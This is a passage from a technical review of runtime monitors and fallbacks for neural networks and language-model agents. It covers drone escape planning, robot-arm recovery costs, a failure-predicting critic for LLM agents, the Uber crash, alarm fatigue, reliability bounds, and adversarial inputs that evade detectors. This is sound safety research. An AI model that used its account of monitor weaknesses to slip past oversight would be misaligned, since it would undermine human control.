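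Handing control to a person works only if that person is alert, understands the problem and has time to act. The self-driving cars that Uber tested in Arizona in 2018 had two kinds of handover, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in its report on a fatal crash. When a car was about to leave its mapped area, it warned the operator in advance and slowed down gradually if the operator did not respond. After a sudden fault, the warning came only as the automation switched off. Both kinds require someone to watch the road for the whole trip, even when no alarm comes.

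A simpler controller, as in the Simplex architecture, can take over within one control step and keep the machine moving. It must not depend on the component that failed. If the network that locates a drone from camera images is wrong, a simple controller that uses the network's position estimate will be wrong too. A controller that doesn't use the camera can usually do only part of the job, such as landing the drone instead of delivering its parcel.

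Retrying suits tasks in which a failed attempt does no lasting harm, but it requires at least one more attempt. Failed attempts by language-model agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, often do no lasting harm. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system by Wang and colleagues that predicts failure partway through a run and restarts unpromising runs. The system reduced the amount of text the model processed by 14.6% to 20.4%, with false alarms on 5% of successful runs.

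A retry can help if the first attempt failed by chance, but not if the task is beyond the model. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, therefore recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure. It also recommends allowing equal numbers of attempts in comparisons, since each extra attempt is another chance to succeed.

### Planning so that a fallback stays within reach

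Suppose a delivery drone uses a camera to avoid obstacles, and the neural network that processes its images fails while the drone is above a busy road. The monitor raises the alarm at once, but landing there would put the drone in traffic. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) solve this in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* by planning for the alarm in advance.

They first define a recovery set, which is a safe set that the system can stay in without the failed network. For the drone, these are the states in which it sits on the ground away from the road. Let x be the system's state, g(x) the measurements that remain reliable, π the simple rule that controls the system after the alarm, and w a disturbance such as wind. If f gives the next state, then X is a recovery set when

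f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ X for every x in X and every possible w

Once the system is inside X, it stays there whatever the wind does.

At every step, the controller computes two plans. One pursues the task, and the other, the escape plan, leads to a recovery set using only the reliable measurements. Both plans must begin with the same action. The controller carries out that action and, if no alarm follows, plans again. If an alarm follows, it can carry out the rest of the escape plan. The escape plan must work for all winds and position errors within stated limits.

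In a simulation, the drone at first kept a landing place on the near side of the road within reach. It slowed down as it approached, and crossed once it had found an escape plan that ended on the far side. With a second controller, which looked for a landing place only after the camera failed, the drone came down on the road. In another test, the drone was about to land when it lost track of its position, and the safe fallback was to climb away. With a controller that had no escape plan, it crashed into the ground. Both tests used a simplified drone and a perfect monitor, so they evaluate the planning but not the detection of errors.

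This approach reduces availability somewhat even if no alarm ever comes, because the drone slows down to keep its escape route open. Designers can make alarms less frequent by planning for larger camera errors, but the drone then moves more cautiously.

Sinha and colleagues also tested a real monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway, where braking to a stop is safe. The network that estimated the aircraft's position was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and they added rain, snow and darkness for the test. They set the alarm using 100 recorded runs and a version of Luo and colleagues' ranking method that uses the first serious error in each run.

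In 900 new runs, the monitor raised almost no alarms on runs without a serious error, even when the permitted risk of missing an error was as low as 5%. With a permitted risk of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that ended in a stop would otherwise have failed. The remaining stops were unnecessary, mostly because a serious error in the position estimate does not always take an aircraft off the runway. The method cannot resume normal operation after an alarm, so each unnecessary stop ended the run.

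### Alarms that come too late

Unlike a drone, a robot arm can stop almost anywhere. But stopping does not complete the task, and *RESCUE* measured what an alarm can still achieve. The study used two networks, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They failed in 262 of 1,562 attempts at simulated tasks.

The researchers saved the complete state of the simulation every eight or ten steps. They then replayed the rest of the attempt from these saved moments in different ways, 128,340 times in all. In some replays the network continued. In others, the arm first followed a fixed recovery script in which it paused, lowered and opened the gripper if necessary, and backed away before the network resumed. They counted a moment as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was 50% or more.

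The table shows how many failed attempts had at least one recoverable moment. For the last two rows, the researchers weakened the network by adding noise to its movements.

| Setting | Failed attempts | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, varied tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, varied tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, moderate noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
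| OpenVLA-OFT, strong noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

The script more than doubled the number of recoverable failures in the first setting but reduced that number in both noisy settings. Whether an alarm is worth acting on can therefore depend on the fallback.

There was also little time to recover. In the first setting, the last recoverable moment typically came at step 44 of 220 if the network continued, and at step 64 with the script. The monitor that raises an alarm when the arm has made no progress for a while did so at step 133 on average. Much of this delay is due to the task rather than the monitor, because many attempts became unrecoverable early. In the OpenVLA-OFT settings, an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

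### The break-even false-alarm rate

A robot can also give up the attempt, return everything to its starting position and try again. *RESCUE* derives how many false alarms a monitor with this fallback can raise before the system would do better without the monitor. It measures every penalty relative to one reset, which counts as 1, and weights time so that a typical successful attempt counts as 0.1.

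Let p be the share of attempts that fail, q the share of failures the monitor catches, and c the cost of one time step. A failed attempt lasts T steps if nobody interrupts it, and the alarm comes at step t. The failed attempt would have needed a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the remaining time:

saving per caught failure = c(T − t)

A false alarm is much more expensive. It adds a reset and makes the robot start a task again that it was about to complete. Let C be the average cost of completing a task from a fresh start without a monitor. If the interrupted attempt would have succeeded after T′ steps and the false alarm came at step t′, then

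cost per false alarm = 1 + C − c(T′ − t′)

The last term is the time the robot no longer spends on the interrupted attempt. At the break-even false-alarm rate f*, total savings equal total costs:

p q c(T − t) = (1 − p) f* [1 + C − c(T′ − t′)]

and therefore

f* = p/(1 − p) × q c(T − t) / [1 + C − c(T′ − t′)]

For OpenVLA-OFT on the varied tasks, the study gives these values for the monitor that checks progress:

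| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of attempts that fail, p | 13.72% |
| Share of failures caught, q | 87.9% |
| Cost of one step, c | 0.1/97 |
| Length of a failed attempt, T | 220 steps |
| Time of a correct alarm, t | 133.0 steps |
| Cost of completing a task without a monitor, C | 0.2972 |
| Natural length of an interrupted success, T′ | 116.0 steps |
| Time of a false alarm, t′ | 61.9 steps |

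In 1,000 attempts, about 137 fail and the monitor catches 121 of them. Each catch saves 0.09 resets, or 10.8 in total. Each false alarm adds 1.24 resets, so nine false alarms add more resets than the catches save. The monitor breaks even when it raises false alarms on 1.01% of the 863 successful attempts.

The researchers set the monitor's threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Its 63 false alarms led to about 78 resets and prevented none. On net, the monitor raised the average number of resets per completed task by 0.0835, from 0.297 to 0.381. For π0.5, the break-even false-alarm rate was 0.45%, and the actual rate was 7.04%.

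Better detection would help only a limited amount. A perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step would save all 220 steps each time, but its break-even rate would be only 2.8% to 3.3% for OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% for π0.5.

None of the other monitors reliably reduced resets per completed task in these two settings either. A trained monitor that reads the network's internal values added the most, at 0.50 resets per completed task. It ranked failures well, but its false-alarm rate was 26.5% instead of the intended 5%. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every attempt still running at step 168 added 0.004, too little to distinguish from zero.

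Switching to the recovery script reduced the cost of alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but the alarms were still not clearly worthwhile. The researchers then chose thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for a 5% false-alarm rate. With these thresholds, five of the eight combinations of monitor and fallback raised no alarms on new attempts.

Monitors reduced resets per completed task in some settings where the network failed more often. The trained monitor did so in three of six tests with the weakened networks. Its largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a setting where 34% of attempts failed. But frequent failures did not guarantee a reduction. With strong noise, 58% of attempts failed, and the monitor that checks progress still added 0.26 resets per task because it missed some failures and caught others late.

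The monitors looked much better on standard scores than on cost. Of 75 checks based on detection or timing, 61 were favourable to the monitors, but none of the 15 checks on cost showed an improvement over having no monitor. The standard scores were more favourable partly because every failure in the study was a timeout, so failed attempts lasted longer than successful ones. A score that only counted elapsed time had a perfect AUROC of 1.

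The timeouts also limit what the cost results mean, because the study took place entirely in simulation, where a failed attempt wastes time but breaks nothing. The researchers chose the costs rather than measuring them on working robots. The monitor that checks progress remained a net loss when they halved the cost of time or multiplied it by five, but they did not vary the harm a failure does. With the published inputs, the same monitor would break even if each failure also did damage worth about 0.6 resets and every correct alarm came in time to prevent that damage. A robot that handles glass or works near people could easily do more damage than that when it fails.

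### The same gap in language-model agents

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found a similar gap in language-model agents between how well a monitor predicts failure and how much it helps. They trained a small language model as a critic that reads an agent's steps and predicts whether the run will fail. The critic's AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

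They compared runs with and without the critic. Let p be the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervention helps when

p r > (1 − p) d, or equivalently p > d/(r + d)

The table gives success rates on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The figures with the critic are for the best of four versions.

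| Agent | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with critic | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

On HotPotQA, the critic helped none of the agents and lowered MiniMax's success rate by about 26 percentage points. Almost all the harm came from alarms in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. After one such alarm, an agent often dropped that answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more alarms. With Qwen, interventions at random moments worked almost as well as the same number of interventions by the critic (49% success against 51%). Allowing interventions only after the fifth step gave 53%.

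Even if the system had predicted failures perfectly and intervened only in runs that were going to fail, success on HotPotQA would have risen by only 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would have added 7 to 11 points, because it leaves both runs undisturbed. However, this requires a second run and a perfect judge of finished runs.

ALFWorld is different because the agents fail most of its tasks. In a trial with 50 tasks, Qwen failed 89% without intervention. Intervention rescued about 12% of the failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes, so the break-even failure rate was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. Qwen's failure rate was higher than this, so the rule predicted a gain, and the full test of 202 tasks showed a gain of 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues treat this result as a sign that intervention helps here, not as a precise estimate of how much. They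 recommend running such a trial before switching on a monitor, but they tested only two simple interventions, and more specific advice to the agent might spoil fewer successes.

### Designers who delay the fallback

False alarms can also lead designers to weaken the fallback. Uber's engineers worried that their test cars would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they added what they called action suppression. When the system detected an emergency that required hard braking, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It gave the operator no warning during that second.

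On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records:

| Time before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | 45 to 44 mph | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
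| 1.2 s | 43 mph | The system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Suppression ends, a warning sounds and the car begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Even after the second had passed, the car did not brake hard. The design allowed hard braking only if it could prevent a collision, not just make one less severe. The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds.

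A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would have hit the woman at about 17 mph instead of 39 if it had braked at the system's full strength as soon as it detected the emergency. But the design also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. An earlier alarm would have helped more. The system had tracked the woman for more than four seconds, but it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path because it discarded her previous positions each time it changed her classification.

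The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since a system under development will produce false alarms. It objected that Uber had removed other protection at the same time, by switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid radar interference and reducing the crew from two operators to one. After the crash, Uber kept the factory system on during tests and allowed its own system to brake hard even when braking could not prevent a collision.

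### Operators who stop responding

A person who receives many false alarms may respond more slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue. Hospitals have measured it in detail, although their bedside monitors mostly compare quantities such as heart rate with fixed limits and do not check neural networks.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. In intensive care, 87% of the alarms about a patient's condition required no action, and on an ordinary ward 99% did not. The researchers then measured how long nurses outside the room took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm:

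| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Median response, intensive care | Median response, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 minutes | 11.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long when nurses had already had the most alarms. On the ward the median hardly changed, but the time by which nurses had answered three quarters of the alarms rose from 18 to 58 minutes. Bonafide and colleagues could not separate the effect of fatigue from that of workload, and the figure of 16 minutes comes from only 27 alarms.

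A larger study by the same team did not confirm the short-term effect. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), only 50 of 11,745 alarms required action, and the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times. Nurses seemed to judge which alarms mattered, responding to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes and to others in 10.4. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in half the time of their colleagues. This fits the researchers' suggestion, quoted in HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*, that years of unnecessary alarms may matter more than a few hours of them.

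In emergency departments, too, a higher alarm rate slows responses only slightly in the short term. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals, about one every 30 seconds at the two busier ones. Staff confirmed the most serious alarms in a median of 11 seconds, and 128 additional alarms per hour added one second to that time. For minor alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and about five additional alarms per hour added one second. However, staff can confirm an alarm without checking the patient, so a quick confirmation can itself be a sign of fatigue.

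Nurses describe this habit in interviews. One says in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* that if the same alarm keeps sounding for a patient who has been there for days, "I would just press the button to silence it." Another described a colleague who noticed a patient's sudden drop in blood pressure too late because someone had silenced the alarm. In one study that *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* reviews, 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

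## What can be guaranteed about a network with a monitor

A guarantee about a monitored network has to cover the inputs it will receive later, not only the ones it was tested on. In safety-critical engineering, a guarantee is usually a limit on a failure rate. An obvious way to calculate this limit is to combine the network's failure rate with its monitor's.

### Why the two rates cannot be multiplied

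Suppose a network gives a wrong answer on one input in 1,000, and its monitor gives a wrong verdict on one input in 1,000. If these mistakes were independent, both would fail on one input in a million. Now suppose that all the mistakes fall on the 1% of inputs that are hard, perhaps because of glare. The network and the monitor each fail on a tenth of the hard inputs, so their overall error rates are still one in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent within this group, both fail on 1% of the hard inputs, or one input in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times the rate if the mistakes were independent across all inputs.

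Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two components, A and B:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here p_A and p_B are the overall failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each component fails on a particular input. The covariance measures how much those chances rise and fall together. In the example it is about 10⁻⁴, far larger than the product p_A p_B, which is 10⁻⁶. Developers rarely know the covariance, and they cannot make it zero by giving the two components to separate teams. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that developers cannot assume such programs fail independently.

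### A monitor that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance when one component is simple enough to be "possibly perfect". A perfect monitor never misses a failure, however long it runs. A failure here means a violation of a safety requirement, so not every wrong answer is a failure. A program can be correct without being perfect, because it can match its written requirements exactly and still fail if those requirements are wrong.

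The idea grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults, so the requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The second channel is hard-wired and much simpler. Experts could plausibly believe that its design had no faults, and could express their remaining doubt as a probability that the design was imperfect.

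The same reasoning works for a network and its monitor. Let p_A be the chance that the network fails on an input and p_B the probability that the monitor is imperfect. There are four cases:

| | Monitor perfect | Monitor imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Network does not fail | No missed failure | No missed failure |
| Network fails | Alarm | Assume a missed failure |

The assumption in the last cell is deliberately harsh, since a flawed monitor would still catch many failures. It gives

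P(missed failure) ≤ P(network fails and monitor is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

This multiplication is valid because whether the monitor has a flaw somewhere is a fact about the monitor as a whole, so knowing it doesn't help predict whether the network will fail on this particular input. Knowing that the monitor's verdict on this input was wrong would help, because it would suggest that the input is hard.

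In practice, assessors do not know either probability, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If they see the network fail in a test, they may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the task, which would affect the monitor too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term for shared faults. For a system that runs continuously, the bound becomes

rate of missed failures ≤ M₁ + F_A × P₁

M₁ is the rate of missed failures due to anything the network and the monitor share, F_A is the network's failure rate, and P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching failures.

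Their worked example is a shutdown system like the one at Sizewell B. They put shared faults at one in 100,000 demands, the main channel's failure rate at one in 1,000 and the probability that the second channel is imperfect at one in 100:

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵

The system should therefore fail on at most about one demand in 50,000. Half of that figure comes from shared faults, so even if the second channel were certain to be perfect, the figure would only halve. The shared-fault value of 10⁻⁵ follows British nuclear guidance, which advises assessors not to claim a lower one.

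The weak point is the probability of imperfection. It is an expert's degree of belief, based on the simplicity of the design, formal proofs and tests, and a single failure in the final tests destroys the claim. Tests without failures help less than one might expect, because a program that fails extremely rarely passes them too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore replace "perfect" with "quasi-perfect", meaning that the second channel fails on less than a tiny share ε of demands. If p_B is now the probability that this channel is not even quasi-perfect, the bound is

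P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A p_B

For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, ε = 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance that the second channel never fails. But almost all of ε is added to the bound. With the other values from the example and no shared faults, the bound rises from 10⁻⁵ to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so a useful guarantee needs a much smaller ε.

### The separate bound for false alarms

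A monitor can be perfect at catching failures and hopeless at avoiding false alarms, as the always-alarm monitor is. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat false alarms separately:

rate of false alarms ≤ M₂ + F_B × P₂

M₂ covers false alarms due to shared parts. P₂ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect with respect to false alarms, and F_B is the rate at which an imperfect monitor raises them. The network's failure rate does not appear because only the monitor can raise a false alarm. If tests support a value of 10⁻³ per hour for F_B, and P₂ is 10⁻³, the monitor's own contribution is at most one false alarm in a million hours. Without such tests, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P₂ might have to be as low as 10⁻⁶ when false alarms are dangerous.

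A monitor's false alarm can be dangerous. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover their Airbus A300 from a series of stalls when a false alarm blanked their main instrument displays. The monitor's rule classed any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as impossible, so when the aircraft did roll faster, the monitor flagged the data connection as faulty and triggered a reset. The monitor applied its rule exactly, so neither a proof that the software implemented the rule correctly nor a high probability of perfection would have prevented the false alarm. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that engineers must assess separately how well a rule matches the event it is supposed to detect.

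### A shared fault in the air

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines stopped for lack of fuel. The tanks that fed the other two were very low, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

Two computers controlled the pumps that move fuel between the tanks. The system compared them and let the one it judged healthier send the commands. Both had known faults, and the chosen computer produced correct commands but could not send them to the pumps.

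A separate component monitored the fuel levels and produced a low-fuel warning, but the computer that displays warnings to the crew ignored it unless both pump computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suppose the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, because a working pump computer could determine the fuel level more accurately. One mistake disabled both the pumps and the warning, because both depended on the same flawed idea of what counts as a healthy computer.

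In the bound, this fault belongs in M₁, and improving the level monitor itself would not reduce it. The investigators recommended that the low-fuel warning always get through. Littlewood and Rushby would also have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause many false alarms.

A monitor can share much more than a health check with the neural network. The state machine for emergency braking is simple enough that it could be perfect, but it misses every pedestrian the network fails to detect. Those failures also belong in M₁, which may then be almost as large as the network's whole failure rate.

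### Why the bound gives learned monitors no credit

Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a neural network can be possibly perfect, and there is no better reason to think a learned monitor can be. In the earlier tests, every learned monitor that accepted a useful share of inputs missed some errors. A monitor that has missed even one is certainly imperfect, so P₁ is 1 and the bound becomes M₁ + F_A. This is no better than the bound for the network alone, even if the monitor in fact prevents many failures.

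Multiplying the ordinary error rates instead makes the covariance matter again, and it can be large. For example, in Dario and colleagues' very noisy runway images, the noise caused both the network and the monitor of its internal values to make errors.

One multiplication remains valid for any monitor:

rate of missed failures = network's failure rate × share of those failures that the monitor misses

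This does not require independence, because the second factor covers only inputs on which the network fails. The factor therefore describes this network and this monitor together, and it may change if either one changes.

### A better network with a worse monitor

Developers retrain networks often, and it would save much work if they could test the monitor once and reuse the result for each new version. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this is safe. They trained a network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions of it during training. They used the same monitor with every version. It had no machine learning, detected obstacles with a laser scanner, and braked when the car came too close to one.

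Each version drove 2,400 trips without the monitor, until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same trips with the monitor and let it brake during the last two seconds before each crash. Version 2 and version 5 were the safest of the five when driving alone:

| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor (version 2 / 5) | Crashes the monitor prevented (version 2 / 5) | Crashes per km, with monitor (version 2 / 5) |
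|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 / 0.29 | 76% / 57% | 0.120 / 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 / 0.32 | 73% / 54% | 0.130 / 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 / 0.51 | 75% / 60% | 0.173 / 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 / 0.55 | 74% / 60% | 0.192 / 0.220 |

Version 5 was safer than version 2 without the monitor but less safe with it, in all four kinds of traffic. Over 100 km with twice the vehicles, version 2 would have crashed 69 times, and the monitor would have prevented about 52 of those crashes, leaving 17. Version 5 would have crashed 51 times, but the monitor would have prevented only 31 of those crashes, leaving 20. Version 5 had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could prevent, so a larger share of its remaining crashes were ones the monitor could not prevent.

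A developer who measured the monitor with version 2 and assumed it would perform the same with version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre on average, but the actual figure was 0.174.

These numbers do not predict how often this happens to real cars. The simulated car was still very immature, the five versions came from one training process, and the experiment left out crashes that unnecessary braking might cause. Every version was also safer with the monitor than without it. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the problem can occur, and recommend testing the network and monitor together after every change.

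This result limits the advantage of the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers change the network without repeating the safety argument. That advantage depends on a monitor and fallback that work whatever the network does. If the monitor works only for some failures, retraining can change how common those failures are.

### A statistical guarantee, box by box

Without a claim of perfection, developers can fall back on counting. If a network's true error rate is p, the chance that n independent test inputs contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, developers need enough inputs to make this chance at most 5%:

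(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% requires testing about 3,000 inputs without an error, or about 4,700 if one of them produces an error.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a guarantee of this kind for a monitor that records the network's internal activity in boxes. It has two levels. At the first level, the samples in each box b give a limit on the error rate inside it:

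P(error rate in b ≤ ε_b) > 1 − δ_b

Here δ_b is the accepted probability that the limit is wrong. The formula for error-free samples shows how much the limit depends on the number of samples in the box:

| Samples in the box, all without error | Limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At the second level, the method estimates how often future inputs will fall inside the known boxes, where the monitor can give a confident verdict. The guarantee does not cover boxes that contain both right and wrong decisions. Bensalem and colleagues want to combine the two levels into one limit on the error rate in operation, but they leave deriving it to future work.

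A simplified case shows what the combination would involve. Suppose 90% of inputs fall into a box with 3,000 error-free samples, 9% fall into a box with 100, and the monitor rejects the remaining 1%. If these shares are exact, the limit on missed errors is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 3% = 0.36% of all inputs

Three quarters of this limit comes from the small box. If the monitor rejected that box too, the limit would fall to 0.09%, but the system would lose another 9% of its inputs, most of which the network probably handles correctly. More samples from the small box would lower the limit without reducing availability.

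Having many boxes also makes it more likely that some limits are wrong. If 100 boxes each have a limit with 95% confidence, up to five limits can be expected to be wrong. For 95% confidence in all 100 at once, each box may need 99.95%. A 0.1% limit then requires about 7,600 error-free samples per box instead of 3,000. These samples should be fresh, because a box that developers drew around correct decisions will contain those decisions by construction. Like conformal calibration, the method assumes that inputs in operation come from the same source as the samples.

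Even the finished guarantee would be weaker than a proof that no failure can occur. Bensalem and colleagues accept this because they consider such a proof infeasible in an uncertain environment.

### Three thousand samples and a billion hours

The usual target for the most serious failures of an airliner is less than one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby explain this figure by considering a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which adds up to about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, each of these 100 failures must occur less than about once in a billion hours for no catastrophe to be expected in the fleet's lifetime.

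By the same arithmetic, supporting this target with 95% confidence requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which would take the fleet of 100 aircraft 10,000 years.

A limit of 0.1% per image is far from this target. A camera that delivers ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 0.1% limit allows 36 wrong answers an hour. Most may be harmless, but nobody can assume that all will be. Five minutes of video also contain 3,000 images but provide less evidence than 3,000 independent samples would, because neighbouring images are almost identical.

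Testing the network and the monitor separately may not save any inputs over testing them together. If the network fails on less than one input in 1,000 and the monitor misses less than one in 1,000 of those failures, the monitor misses a failure on less than one input in a million. Supporting the first claim takes about 3,000 inputs without a failure, and supporting the second takes about 3,000 failures, all of which the monitor catches. If the network fails on one input in 1,000, collecting those failures from ordinary use takes three million inputs, as many as testing the whole system directly. Developers can produce failures faster in simulation, but then they have to show that the simulated failures resemble the real ones. After retraining, they may have to start again.

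### What regulators ask for

Littlewood and Rushby cite aviation guidelines for conventional software under which a system that needs level A, the highest level of assurance, can combine a main component built to the lower level C with a monitor built to level A. A learned monitor that cannot meet level A does not qualify for this arrangement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing separate rules for machine learning. Its latest final guidance, Issue 2 of its AI Concept Paper, dates from March 2024 and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In November 2025 it published its first proposed regulation on trustworthy AI, which it describes as a response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal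 will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper in June, with comments open until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no person present. With nobody there to take over, the fallback after an alarm would have to be automatic or remote.

The guidance on monitors concentrates on the operational design domain (ODD). *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) summarises it as requiring systems to monitor environmental conditions during operation and check whether they match the training data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers must demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD. These requirements mainly address unfamiliar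 conditions, so a monitor can satisfy them and still miss the network's errors on familiar inputs.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect falling performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also warns that a person "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a workable role, including training, alerts and a way to override the system. The paper sets no limit on missed errors or false alarms. EASA asks for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how far people rely on the system.

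The main new document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a preliminary form of standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers AI in safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles, except mopeds, and deals with dangerous behaviour of the whole vehicle. The contents list of ISO's draft includes sections on designing metrics and thresholds and on architectural measures for AI systems. According to the trade publication All About Industries, no single metric or final test report is enough under the document, and the evidence includes runtime safeguards and monitoring in operation.

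Developers bring such evidence together in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues argue that the safety case must also show that the system will remain safe throughout its life. The system should therefore record violations of its safety requirements, and developers should plan how they will respond to alarms and correct the underlying problems. In February 2026, ISO moved the car document to the stage for documents that need revision.

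## Monitors facing inputs chosen to cause harm

A failure rate depends on the inputs a system receives as well as on the system. Bensalem and colleagues define it as a sum over all possible inputs, in which each failure counts according to how often its input occurs:

failure rate = Σ_x O(x) × 1[f(x) ≠ y(x)]

O(x) is the probability of receiving input x, f(x) is the network's answer and y(x) is the correct one. The last factor is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 otherwise.

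Suppose a monitored network lets a wrong answer through on one input in a million. An attacker who finds one of those inputs can send it a thousand times and cause a thousand failures. The attacker has changed O(x) but not the network or its monitor. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that any classifier with even one error is vulnerable to this if it has to answer every input. Guarantees from error-free samples or conformal calibration no longer apply, because the attacker's inputs don't come from the same distribution as the samples.

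Many published detectors of deliberately altered inputs failed against attackers who knew how the detectors worked. Some monitors miss altered inputs even when the attacker doesn't try to evade them. *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) presents a hardware monitor that checks whether eight quantities, such as the network's confidence, lie within their usual ranges for the predicted class. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, it reliably detected damage to the network's stored values when the damage reduced accuracy, but it mostly could not tell altered images from normal ones.

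### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has changed slightly to make the network misclassify it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that rejecting such an input is closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems, even though the monitor doesn't need to know the right answer.

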